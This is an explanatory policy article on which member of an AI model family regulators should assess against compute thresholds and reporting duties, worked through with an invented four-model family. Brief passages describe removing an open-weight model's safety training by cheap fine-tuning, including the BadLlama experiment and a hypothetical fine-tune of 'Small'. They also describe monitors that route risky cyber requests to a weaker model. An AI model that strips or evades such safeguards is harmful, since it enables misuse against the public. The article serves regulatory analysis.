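# Which model in an AI model family should be assessed for regulatory thresholds and reporting

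## Model families, thresholds and reports

A model family is a group of AI models, called members, that a developer or regulator treats as related, usually because they share training, design or a name. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually release a big model along with smaller ones that cost less to run and versions specialised for a job such as programming.

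Several governments regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models. Depending on the jurisdiction, a developer may have to assess a model for severe risks, publish a report about it, or tell an agency when something goes wrong. These duties generally apply to individual models, so a regulator dealing with a model family has to decide which model to measure, which one the report should describe, and whether the same duties apply to the others.

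### What goes into a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely.

Two counts describe such a run fairly well: the number of parameters, and the number of tokens that pass through the model (text used twice counts twice). Together they give an estimate of training compute, the total arithmetic in the run. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step:

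FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each training token, the model uses each parameter in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six operations per parameter per token. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* for GPT-3, a model that OpenAI built in 2020. Its 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens give 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The method leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, which typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total. For designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only those active parameters.

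Models of very different sizes can take similar amounts of compute to train. RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, has 355 million parameters and took 4.26 × 10^21 FLOP. One of the smaller GPT-3 models has seven times as many parameters but took only slightly more compute, 4.77 × 10^21 FLOP, because it was trained on 300 billion tokens while RoBERTa-Large was trained on 2 trillion.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The first, pretraining, is a long training run on raw text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers use this stage to teach models to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful assistants. Fine-tuning is a broader term for further training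 of an existing model. It can involve only a few thousand examples of a single task, or it can use a substantial amount of compute.

Fine-tuning creates a new model by adjusting an existing model's parameters, while distillation trains a model (the student) on text generated by another (the teacher). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) summarises the definition of distillation in the first version of New York's law on advanced AI as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Testing is needed to determine whether the student's capabilities are equivalent to the teacher's.

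A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. People can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### What a threshold does, and what a report does

Legislators use a threshold to decide whom a law covers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the advantages of such a threshold are mostly practical. Outsiders can in principle verify the amount of compute, and developers can estimate it before training starts, so they learn early whether the law will apply. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model. But the paper cautions that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms will let developers build very capable models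 below the threshold.

The two most important thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher, in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the EU provision, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless shown otherwise, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, shows that California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York's RAISE Act now follows California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

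A law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many more models than one with a threshold of 10^26. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites counts by the research group Epoch AI: at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and only a handful were thought to have passed 10^26.

A report tells a regulator or the public about a model that the law already covers. Under SB 53, a developer must publish one before or when it releases a new frontier model, the statute's term for a broadly capable model above the threshold. The report gives the release date, the languages the model handles, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the purpose of reporting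 is to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can draw on. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers file a more technical report with a national registry, covering details such as a model's size, training data and test results.

Choosing the wrong model from a family causes different problems for thresholds and for reports. If a regulator assesses only a small model against the threshold, a family that contains a very powerful model may fall outside the law altogether. A report that describes only the largest model may be accurate but still give readers little information about the smaller model that most customers use.

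### One name, many models

GPT-3 shows how widely the models in one family can vary in size. Brown and colleagues trained and tested eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of the model most people know as GPT-3. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute also varied by a factor of about 1,400, from 2.25 × 10^20 to 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

None of the eight models comes near a modern threshold; the largest used about a thirtieth of 10^25 FLOP. But if a legislature in 2020 had set a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, three of the eight would have been above it and five below, even though all eight were published in the same paper and built to the same basic design.

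The eight models also responded differently to the same change in prompt. On a test that asked for the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues put worked examples before the question. The largest model's accuracy rose from 76% to 86%, while the smallest model's performance fell by almost 20%. The largest model's results alone would therefore have been a bad guide to using the smallest.

Brown and colleagues trained all eight models on the same number of tokens and left fine-tuning to future work. McKernon and colleagues mistakenly describe the eight as also differing in the amount and source of their training data, and as fine-tuned for different purposes. More varied models came later, and by 2024, by McKernon and colleagues' count, at least fifty models could be called "GPT-3".

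Anthropic's Claude family raises the problem at today's thresholds. On 4 December 2026 the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them clearly less. They included models that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the models called Mythos and Fable were above the line, probably along with Opus 5.5, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it. Developers usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, but if this guess is roughly right, the 10^26 line divides the Claude family and even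 the Opus series.

McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, used alone, can miss capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, a change that McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, which is a reason for some caution about outside counts of models above a threshold, such as those Sexton cites.

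### Four questions and an invented family

A regulator dealing with model families must answer four questions. The first is what counts as one family, which could be every model called Claude, every model called Opus, or only the models that descend from a single training run. The second is which member to assess. If one member's assessment or report stands for the others, that member is the representative model. The third is which dimension, or quantity, to rank members by, such as parameters, training compute, training data or the score on a test of a dangerous capability. The fourth is what the other members inherit. Inheritance here means a rule by which a model takes on duties because of a related model, whatever its own measurements.

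If a regulator treats every model as its own family, it doesn't have to choose a representative or apply one model's reporting standard to others, but it may have many reports to read. A broader definition of the family reduces the number of reports but makes the choice of representative much more important. McKernon and colleagues propose that the most capable member on each dimension represent the family and that all members meet its reporting standard, but lawmakers in Europe and the United States have chosen differently.

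Developers disclose too little for anyone to work through these rules with a real model family, so the four models in the table and all their figures are invented. Their imaginary developer released Large first, then Medium, Small and Code.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on a cyberattack test | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 trillion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10^26 | 60% | closed |
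| Medium | 250 billion | 40 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 45% | closed |
| Small | 20 billion | 40 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 20% | open |
| Code | 250 billion | Medium's 40 trillion, plus material on software and security | 7 × 10^25 | 75% | closed |

The compute figures for the first three models come directly from the formula. For Large, the calculation is 6 × 2 trillion × 30 trillion = 3.6 × 10^26.

The developer trained Medium and Small on 40 trillion tokens each, of which Large generated 4 trillion, so both models are partly distilled from Large. The totals in the table cover each model's own training and exclude the compute used to generate those tokens.

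Code is more closely related to Medium. The developer trained Medium's finished parameters further on software and security, using 10^25 FLOP. By the formula, that is enough compute for about 6.7 trillion more tokens, a sixth of the number used to train Medium. The score on the cyberattack test rose from 45% to 75%.

If a regulator assesses each model separately, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers only Large, while a threshold of 10^25 FLOP also covers Medium and Code. Small falls below both thresholds, although it is the only one of the four models that the public can download and retrain.

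The models rank differently depending on what is measured. Large ranks first on parameters and compute but last on training tokens. Code scores 75% on the cyberattack test and Large scores 60%, although Code used about a fifth as much compute. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and no rule about families would therefore cover Large but not Code.

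## What counts as one family

In the invented family above, Large and Code have the same developer but come from separate training runs. Whether a report on Large could also cover Code depends on how a regulator defines the family.

Regulators have a reason to group models because many are near-duplicates. As Casper, Bailey and Schreier point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning of the same base model. Such models often, but not always, behave alike, and putting each through the same requirements may be redundant. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, but they leave open how to do it. A regulator could define a family by the developer's product name, descent from one pre-training run, similarity of behaviour or capability,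 or release date.

### Names and dates

A regulator can group models by product name or release date without seeing any of the developer's files, and both customers and officials know which models share a name. But the developer picks the name, usually for marketing reasons, and can change it very easily. A company could keep a worrying model out of a family's report by calling it something else, or reuse an old report by keeping the old name on a new model. Even when developers name models honestly, names such as Claude and GPT-3 cover very different models.

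A date boundary treats everything a developer releases within a set period as one family. This makes some sense because test results become outdated as methods improve. McKernon and colleagues put a two-year limit on a family in their registry proposal. But two models released in the same month may have nothing else in common, and developers often keep updating a model long after its launch.

To apply the EU AI Act's deadlines, officials need to know when an updated model is still the same model. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission interprets this extra time as covering an older model for its whole lifecycle, so a developer can keep improving a model released in July 2025 without losing the extension. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines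 Insights* (2025), an outside company that significantly changes the same model does not seem to get the extra time for its modified version, and the firm expects questions about how this will work in practice.

### Descent and the EU's idea of a lifecycle

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) group versions into one model mainly by the pre-training run they come from. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Any later changes the provider makes, or hires someone else to make, are part of the same model, whether they happen before or after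 it goes on sale. Under the guidelines, a chatbot version, a coding version and a later update are all one model if the provider built them from the same pre-training run.

The Commission takes a broad view of what counts as one model because developers work in overlapping steps, which makes it difficult to say where one model stops and another starts. They distil models, merge the weights of several, or quantise them (store the parameters with less numerical precision). A broad view also suits the Act, under which providers of the most advanced models are expected to keep assessing and reducing risks throughout the lifecycle. Providers don't have to restart this work after an update, but they have to include the update in the ongoing assessment and keep the documentation current.

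Under the narrower view in an earlier working paper, a provider's own modification could create a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that under the final guidelines such a modification is "never a new model". The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

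If families are defined by descent, developers can't easily game the definition by renaming models, because their training records show what each model descends from. Outsiders seldom see those records, though, and the definition can produce odd families. Brown and colleagues trained the eight sizes of GPT-3 separately, so by descent they are eight families with one member each. A merged model descends from two or more pre-training runs, so it has more than one possible family. The guidelines add up the compute of all the merged models, but they don't assign the result to any one lineage.

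A single lineage can also include very different models, because the Commission sets no limit on how far a provider may develop a model before it counts as a new one. Code is the same model as Medium in EU terms, even though further training made Code far better at cyberattacks.

### When another company changes the model

Different rules apply to a downstream company, which modifies a model without acting for the original provider. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

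Suppose an outside company had made Code out of Medium. Medium took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is 2 × 10^25. The extra training took 10^25, only half of what the test requires, so the outside company would not become a provider. (The table's figures leave out the compute used to generate training text, some of which the EU counts. Including it would only raise the bar.)

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out of the formula in the previous section. The test's threshold of a third of the compute therefore becomes a third of the tokens, or about 13 trillion for Medium. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a bigger model, so a fixed threshold would catch modifications of large models much more readily than equivalent modifications of small ones.

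California's legislature set fixed thresholds for fine-tunes in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the bill's final version would have covered a fine-tune of an already covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. A fine-tune of Large with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed that compute threshold but not the EU's, which for Large is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 53, which California enacted, uses the words "substantially modified" instead of a number.

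If a company that modifies a model doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission instead sets the cutoff for becoming a provider at a third of a legal threshold. That cutoff is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise. Oddly, the outside company that made Code with 10^25 FLOP would become a provider if it could not find out or estimate Medium's compute, but not if it could.

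A company that passes the test has to document only its own changes and new training data. The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the modified version then counts as having systemic risk too. Its new provider must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. Such cases should be rare for now, since the Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as exceptional.

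Companies might try to avoid the rules by splitting the work among themselves. The lifecycle includes work done on the provider's behalf, so a contractor hired to fine-tune a model does not become a downstream company. Cases where a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service are harder. The Commission would decide these individually, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. Casper and colleagues are stricter about partnerships, and their accounting rules treat companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer.

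The weak point of the one-third test is its use of compute to judge how much a model has changed. The Commission expects this much extra training to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiments, and less training may also do so. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that lawyers have seen institutions fine-tune open-weight models with fairly small data sets and far less than a third of the compute, and that this still quickly and materially changed what the models could do. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests the test will miss some of the modifications that regulators would most want to know about.

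### Measuring whether behaviour has changed

A regulator could instead test the original and modified models and compare them. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how to do this. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published it in a collection meant to inform work under the AI Act, but outside experts wrote it and it does not represent the Commission's position. The study proposes two direct measurements.

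One compares capability profiles. Testers give both models tasks of graded difficulty, estimate each model's level in four broad cognitive domains, and add up the differences, ignoring their signs:

distance = sum over the domains of |original level − modified level|

If a modification raises one capability by 5 points, lowers another by 2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the distance is 7. Testers could instead use only the largest change, which here is 5. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it reflects every change. Distances from successive modifications can also be added together, provided that the modifications don't move the same capability in opposite directions. That would be useful for a model that passes through several companies, each making a modest change.

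The other measurement compares individual answers. Both models take a multiple-choice test, and the testers record the probability that each model gives to every option. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so a measure named CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement) corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA score of 1 means the models always make the same choice with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models with the same accuracies would. Suppose the cyberattack test has four options per question, and testers record only the chosen answers. Medium scores 45% and Code 75%. If the two were independent, both would be right on 0.45 × 0.75, or about 33.8%, of the questions. They would pick the same wrong option on another 0.55 × 0.25 / 3, or about 4.6%, so their expected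 agreement is about 38%. If the models actually agree on 60% of the questions, CAPA is (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.35.

The two methods can give conflicting results. Models with identical profiles may get different questions right, while a modification that leaves most answers unchanged may still greatly improve performance on the hardest questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the profiles, which depend less on the choice of test and suit the Act's focus on models that can do a wide range of tasks. But they accept that a profile may hardly change if a model has improved at only a few specific tasks.

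That is a serious drawback for a regulator worried about cyberattacks, because the narrow improvement may be the dangerous one. Comparing answers on a security test would pick out Code better. Capability profiles also leave out propensity, which is what a model tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave that problem to later work.

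They set no threshold for either measurement because they regard that as a policy choice, but they explain how a regulator could find a substitute that takes less work than testing every model. Researchers would take one method of modification, vary its settings across several models, and measure how much the profiles change. For example, they might quantise some language models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter. If the settings predict the change well enough, the regulator can set a threshold on the settings instead.

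No such published evidence supports the one-third test, and a single compute figure may not suit every method. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small set of added parameters and use much less compute than adjusting the whole model. Adding skills or knowledge to a model is also much harder than removing them.

The study compares a modified model with its original. Using similarity to sort a whole family is harder, because two models can each be similar to a third but not to each other. Suppose a regulator groups models whose cyberattack scores are within 15 points of each other. Large, at 60%, is close enough to both Medium and Code, but Medium and Code are 30 points apart. Unless the rule had a further condition, such as a common developer, it would also group competitors' models that happen to have similar scores.

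### Hard cases

**A distilled model with its own pre-training run.** Distillation can link a teacher model and a student model even when no weights pass between them. According to Casper and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation from its R1 model to develop DeepSeek-V3. If families are defined by descent, a student with its own large pre-training run belongs to a separate family. It is probably also a separate model under the EU guidelines, since a new run begins a new lifecycle. The guidelines are less clear about a student without a large run of its own, because the Commission names distillation among the techniques that blur the line between models. Teacher and student would count as one family under a naming test if they shared a name, under a release-date test if they were released close enough together, and under a behavioural test only if the student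 had learned enough from the teacher. Whether the teacher's compute should count towards the student's total is a separate question.

Suppose the developer retires Large, pre-trains a replacement from scratch and sells it under the same name. If a family is defined by name, a report on the old model might still be taken to cover the replacement, which could be much more capable. Defining a family by descent would separate the two immediately, and an EU provider would have to document the replacement as a new model. Behavioural testing would separate them if they performed differently, and a date rule would do so only if the replacement came late enough.

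Some models can be run at low or high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text the model works through before it answers. The weights are the same at every setting, so by descent there is one model. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat better prompts, different ways of sampling answers and added tools as techniques that leave the underlying model unchanged, even if they improve its results. Reasoning effort seems to belong with these. A tester who looked only at scores might still conclude there were two models, and a developer could sell the settings under two names or launch them months apart. It makes more sense to count one model and test it at the highest effort on offer.

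Some products send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Casper and colleagues distinguish a model, which is a trained network, from a system, which combines one or more models with other software. A routed product is a system, and its name covers whatever models the developer currently uses in it. The product may have launched before any of those models. If families are defined by descent, the models are grouped by pre-training run. Under the EU guidelines, a provider that builds its own models into a product on sale has placed those models on the market, so the duties apply to each one. Behavioural tests of the product as a whole could mislead, because a tester whose questions all look easy may never reach the strongest model.

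**A stranger's fine-tune of open weights.** Suppose someone downloads Small and trains it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, so that it answers requests it used to refuse. By the formula, this takes 6 × 20 billion × 10 million, or 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. The one-third test for Small requires 1.6 × 10^24, more than a million times as much, so the stranger does not become a provider. The fine-tune descends from Small but falls outside its EU lifecycle, which includes only work by Small's provider or on its behalf. The stranger can give it any name and release it years later. Behavioural testing could reveal the change, but a capability profile might miss it, because the fine-tune changed what the model tends to do and may not have added any skill.

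The Commission justifies placing duties on those who make major changes to a model with systemic risk by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large changes will affect the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They know of no technique that puts an upper bound on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they are sceptical that anyone will develop one soon.

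### The example family under each boundary

To apply a date boundary to the four invented models, suppose Large came out in January, Medium and Small in June, and Code the following February.

| Boundary | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| Product name | All four together, if the developer sells them under one brand |
| Descent from one pre-training run | Large alone; Medium with Code; Small alone |
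| Cyberattack scores within 15 points | Large fits with Medium and with Code, which do not fit with each other; Small alone |
| Release within 12 months of the first member | Large, Medium and Small together; Code alone |

The date boundary separates Code from Medium, although the two models share six-sevenths of Code's training compute. Grouping by descent keeps them together, even if the developer renames Code or delays its release. That makes descent the best starting point of the four, but a regulator would still need to test later versions for dangerous capabilities, because a report on Medium could omit what Code can do. Grouping by descent also puts Large and Small each in a family of its own. If a regulator wants an assessment of Large to cover Small, it needs a broader rule, such as one that groups all the models a developer distils from one another.

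## The most capable member as the family's representative

After grouping several models into a family, a regulator has to choose which of them the report should describe. McKernon and colleagues propose a registry in which the report would describe the most capable member on each dimension, and they set out in detail how this could work.

### The registry proposal

An earlier proposal, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), had no rule for model families. It called for developers to confidentially tell their governments the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of any model above a threshold, which would be near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Using an unregistered model above the threshold would be illegal, so each new one would need its own registration.

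Gillian Hadfield then co-wrote the 2024 proposal, which is much more detailed. Under it, a developer must register a model before releasing it to the public if the model meets any of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 (100 trillion) training tokens;
- at least 10^12 (a trillion) active parameters;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data about a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if it has proved able to make work in such a field easier for newcomers.

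The numbers are only examples, which McKernon and colleagues chose so as to leave out every model released before 2024.

A complete submission describes the model's size, compute, training data and general design, along with its security, its uses, any test results and how the developer monitors it after release. Filing all this for every fine-tune would burden both developers and registry staff. A developer can therefore add a new version to an existing family, whose entry gives full details only of the most capable member on each of four dimensions:

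1. model size;
2. total compute used in training and retraining;
3. amount of training data;
4. specific powerful capabilities, such as producing hazardous information about chemical or nuclear weapons, making deepfakes, replicating autonomously or helping with cyberwarfare.

McKernon and colleagues would prefer to rank members by capability tests alone, but they thought the tests available in 2024 were not good enough, so size, compute and data are stand-ins until better tests are available.

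The developer makes a complete submission for a new version only if it beats the family's previous best on some dimension by a set margin (McKernon and colleagues suggest 20%) or reaches a fixed score, such as 80%, on a capability test. For any other version, the developer reports only the name. The name is still useful because the proposal requires companies to check that the models they use are on the registry.

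Developers would check their entries twice a year, even if they had released nothing new, because officials would want to know if a company weakened a model's security or opened up access to it long after launch. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed quarterly reports, but McKernon and colleagues thought these would put constant pressure on developers and add little information about safety. They thought yearly updates would leave entries out of date.

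The proposal also sets an age limit for families, but gives two figures. In one passage, a version released three years after the first registration needs a complete submission. In another, a model deployed more than two years after the first registration must go into a new family, which makes the three-year limit redundant. The limit reflects how fast training methods improve. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model released at the end of the two years could match one from the beginning that took six to eight times as much compute. The newer model might be smaller on every other measure, so only a capability test would show that it was as capable as the older one.

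The starting point for the 20% margin is unclear too. If officials compare each version with the best so far, including versions registered only by name, a developer could double the model's size over five releases, each 15% larger than the last, without making a second complete submission.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, avoided this problem by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. It called for a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated, or if automated tests showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as raw compute.

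The policy's replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no numerical margin. The company publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed publicly. It also reports on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, and it expects to analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping.

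A numerical margin is easier to enforce, but only if the numbers are accurate. McKernon and colleagues would accept compute figures within 10% of an independent assessment. If a developer reported the old model's compute 10% too high and the new model's 10% too low, true compute could rise by about 47% before reported compute rose by 20%.

### The rule applied to the example family

Suppose the developer of the four invented models registers Large first. Large qualifies for the registry on both compute and size. The other three fall below the general thresholds, but each took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so any of them qualifies if it makes cyberattacks easier for newcomers. Suppose officials decide that Medium and Code meet this condition.

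| New member | Parameters | Compute | Training tokens | Cyberattack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, compared with Large | 88% fewer | 83% less | 33% more | 25% lower (15 points) |
| Code, compared with the best of Large and Medium | 88% fewer | 81% less | 17% more | 25% higher (15 points) |

Medium needs a complete submission because it used 33% more training data than Large, even though it is much smaller and worse at cyberattacks. Medium then represents the family on training data, and Large represents it on everything else.

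The choice of measure can also change which model represents a real family. Between Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, Maverick would represent the family on total size, and Scout on training data and compute. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, according to Microsoft Azure's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Since both models use only 17 billion parameters on each token, the formula for training compute gives about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick.

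Whether Code needs a complete submission depends on how officials read "20%". Code scored 75% on the cyberattack test and Large scored 60%. In relative terms, Code's score is 25% higher, which calls for a complete submission. In percentage points, it is only 15 higher, so the developer would report just Code's name. The relative reading seems more natural because the margins for size, compute and data are also relative. If officials used percentage points, the registry would have a full description of Medium but only the name of Code, the family's most capable model at cyberattacks.

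Relative margins work badly at both ends of a test's scale. With a 20% margin, an improvement from 5% to 6% would require a complete submission, while a model could not beat a previous best of 84% by enough without scoring more than 100%. A fixed score is therefore an important second trigger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this coding model was the first the company had treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the category for models that could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. OpenAI did so as a precaution because the model had passed fixed thresholds on all three of the company's main cybersecurity tests. The model scored 90% on one of these tests, up from its predecessor's 87%, and did not improve on another, so a 20% margin on either test would not have triggered a submission.

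Officials can apply a margin to capability only if someone has tested the new version. At first, McKernon and colleagues would have developers share the results of whatever tests they had run, without requiring any particular test. A developer that never ran the cyberattack test on Code would have no score to compare with Large's, and could report the name alone.

The proposal does not let open and closed models share a family, so Small, as an open model, would need its own family and a complete submission if it qualified for the registry. If officials decided that a model scoring 20% does not make cyberattacks easier for newcomers, the registry would omit the only member that anyone can download.

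### The argument for a single representative

McKernon and colleagues give a brief reason for describing the most capable members, which is that governments are most likely to be interested in them. A fuller argument for assessing one model on behalf of a family would run as follows:

1. A regulator can rank the members of a family by capability.
2. The higher a member ranks, the more risk it poses.
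3. An assessment of the top member therefore sets an upper bound on the risk from the others.
4. Assessing the others separately would cost more than it would reveal.

**Ranking the members.** Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and one weighted combination of the twelve scores accounted for 79.4% of the variation between configurations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that a single capability number for each model predicts its benchmark scores well.

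A ranking of models that is good overall can still be wrong about a particular skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mentions an analysis with a second component nicknamed "Claudiness", a pattern of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics that is common among Anthropic's models. Zhu tried predicting scores on each of four benchmarks of economically useful work from the other eleven benchmarks. With the prediction methods that fitted best, three factors did slightly better than one, reducing the squared error by 0.037 on scores scaled to a variance of 1. One factor did better with another type of method, so this is modest evidence.

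Zhu's data may also make ranking models within a family look easier than it is. The configurations come from many companies and different dates, and release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Members of one family are often released together, so a regulator ranking them can't rely on newer models usually beating older ones.

Specialised versions are the most obvious problem, because a version can be the most capable in its family at one task but not at others. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of the general model GPT-5.2 adapted for programming. GPT-5.2-Codex was the most capable model at cyberattacks that OpenAI had deployed, but on a test of fixing errors in biology experiments it scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Thinking, a version of the general model.

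Ranking by size is even less reliable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results, but model size explained only 25% of the variation in that factor. McKernon and colleagues avoid depending on one overall ranking by choosing a top member for each dimension. This is more complicated than having one representative, since a family could have four or more.

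A model that can't find a software vulnerability is of little help to someone trying to exploit one. Developers take this link between capability and risk into account. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its coding tools, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, because GPT-5.2 is less capable at cyberattacks.

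But OpenAI controls access to both models. If the weaker model has open weights and the stronger one does not, the weaker one may pose more risk, because users can remove its safeguards. McKernon and colleagues cite the BadLlama experiment, in which researchers easily undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They also accept that small specialised models can be dangerous, so they set the compute threshold for high-risk fields at a thousandth of the general one. Risk therefore rises with capability most reliably among models with similar safeguards and access, and Small does not meet that condition.

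A negative result for the most capable member can cover the whole family. Suppose officials consider any model dangerous if it scores 70% or more on the cyberattack test. Large scores 60%, so if no other member is better at cyberattacks, none of them can reach 70%. Google DeepMind used this reasoning for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model built from Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) notes that Pro had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels and that Flash was less capable than Pro. The company therefore relied on Pro's results and judged Flash acceptable to release.

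This reasoning fails if the regulator misidentifies the most capable member. Code scores 75%, so it is dangerous by this standard, although Large is not. A model's generation matters as well as its size. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Flash significantly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model of the previous generation, across a range of benchmarks. An assessment of 2.5 Pro would not have given an upper bound on 3 Flash's capabilities.

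The top member's score also has to reflect everything it can do. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge about biological threats, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer to 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which explained why GPT-5.2-Thinking appeared to do worse. If a regulator had used its raw score as the upper bound for the family, the bound would have been too low for any member that refused less often. To account for this, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

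Officials learn much less about the rest of the family from a positive result than from a negative one. If they lowered the danger line to 50%, Large would be over it, but they would still have to test Medium and Small to learn that those models, at 45% and 20%, are below it.

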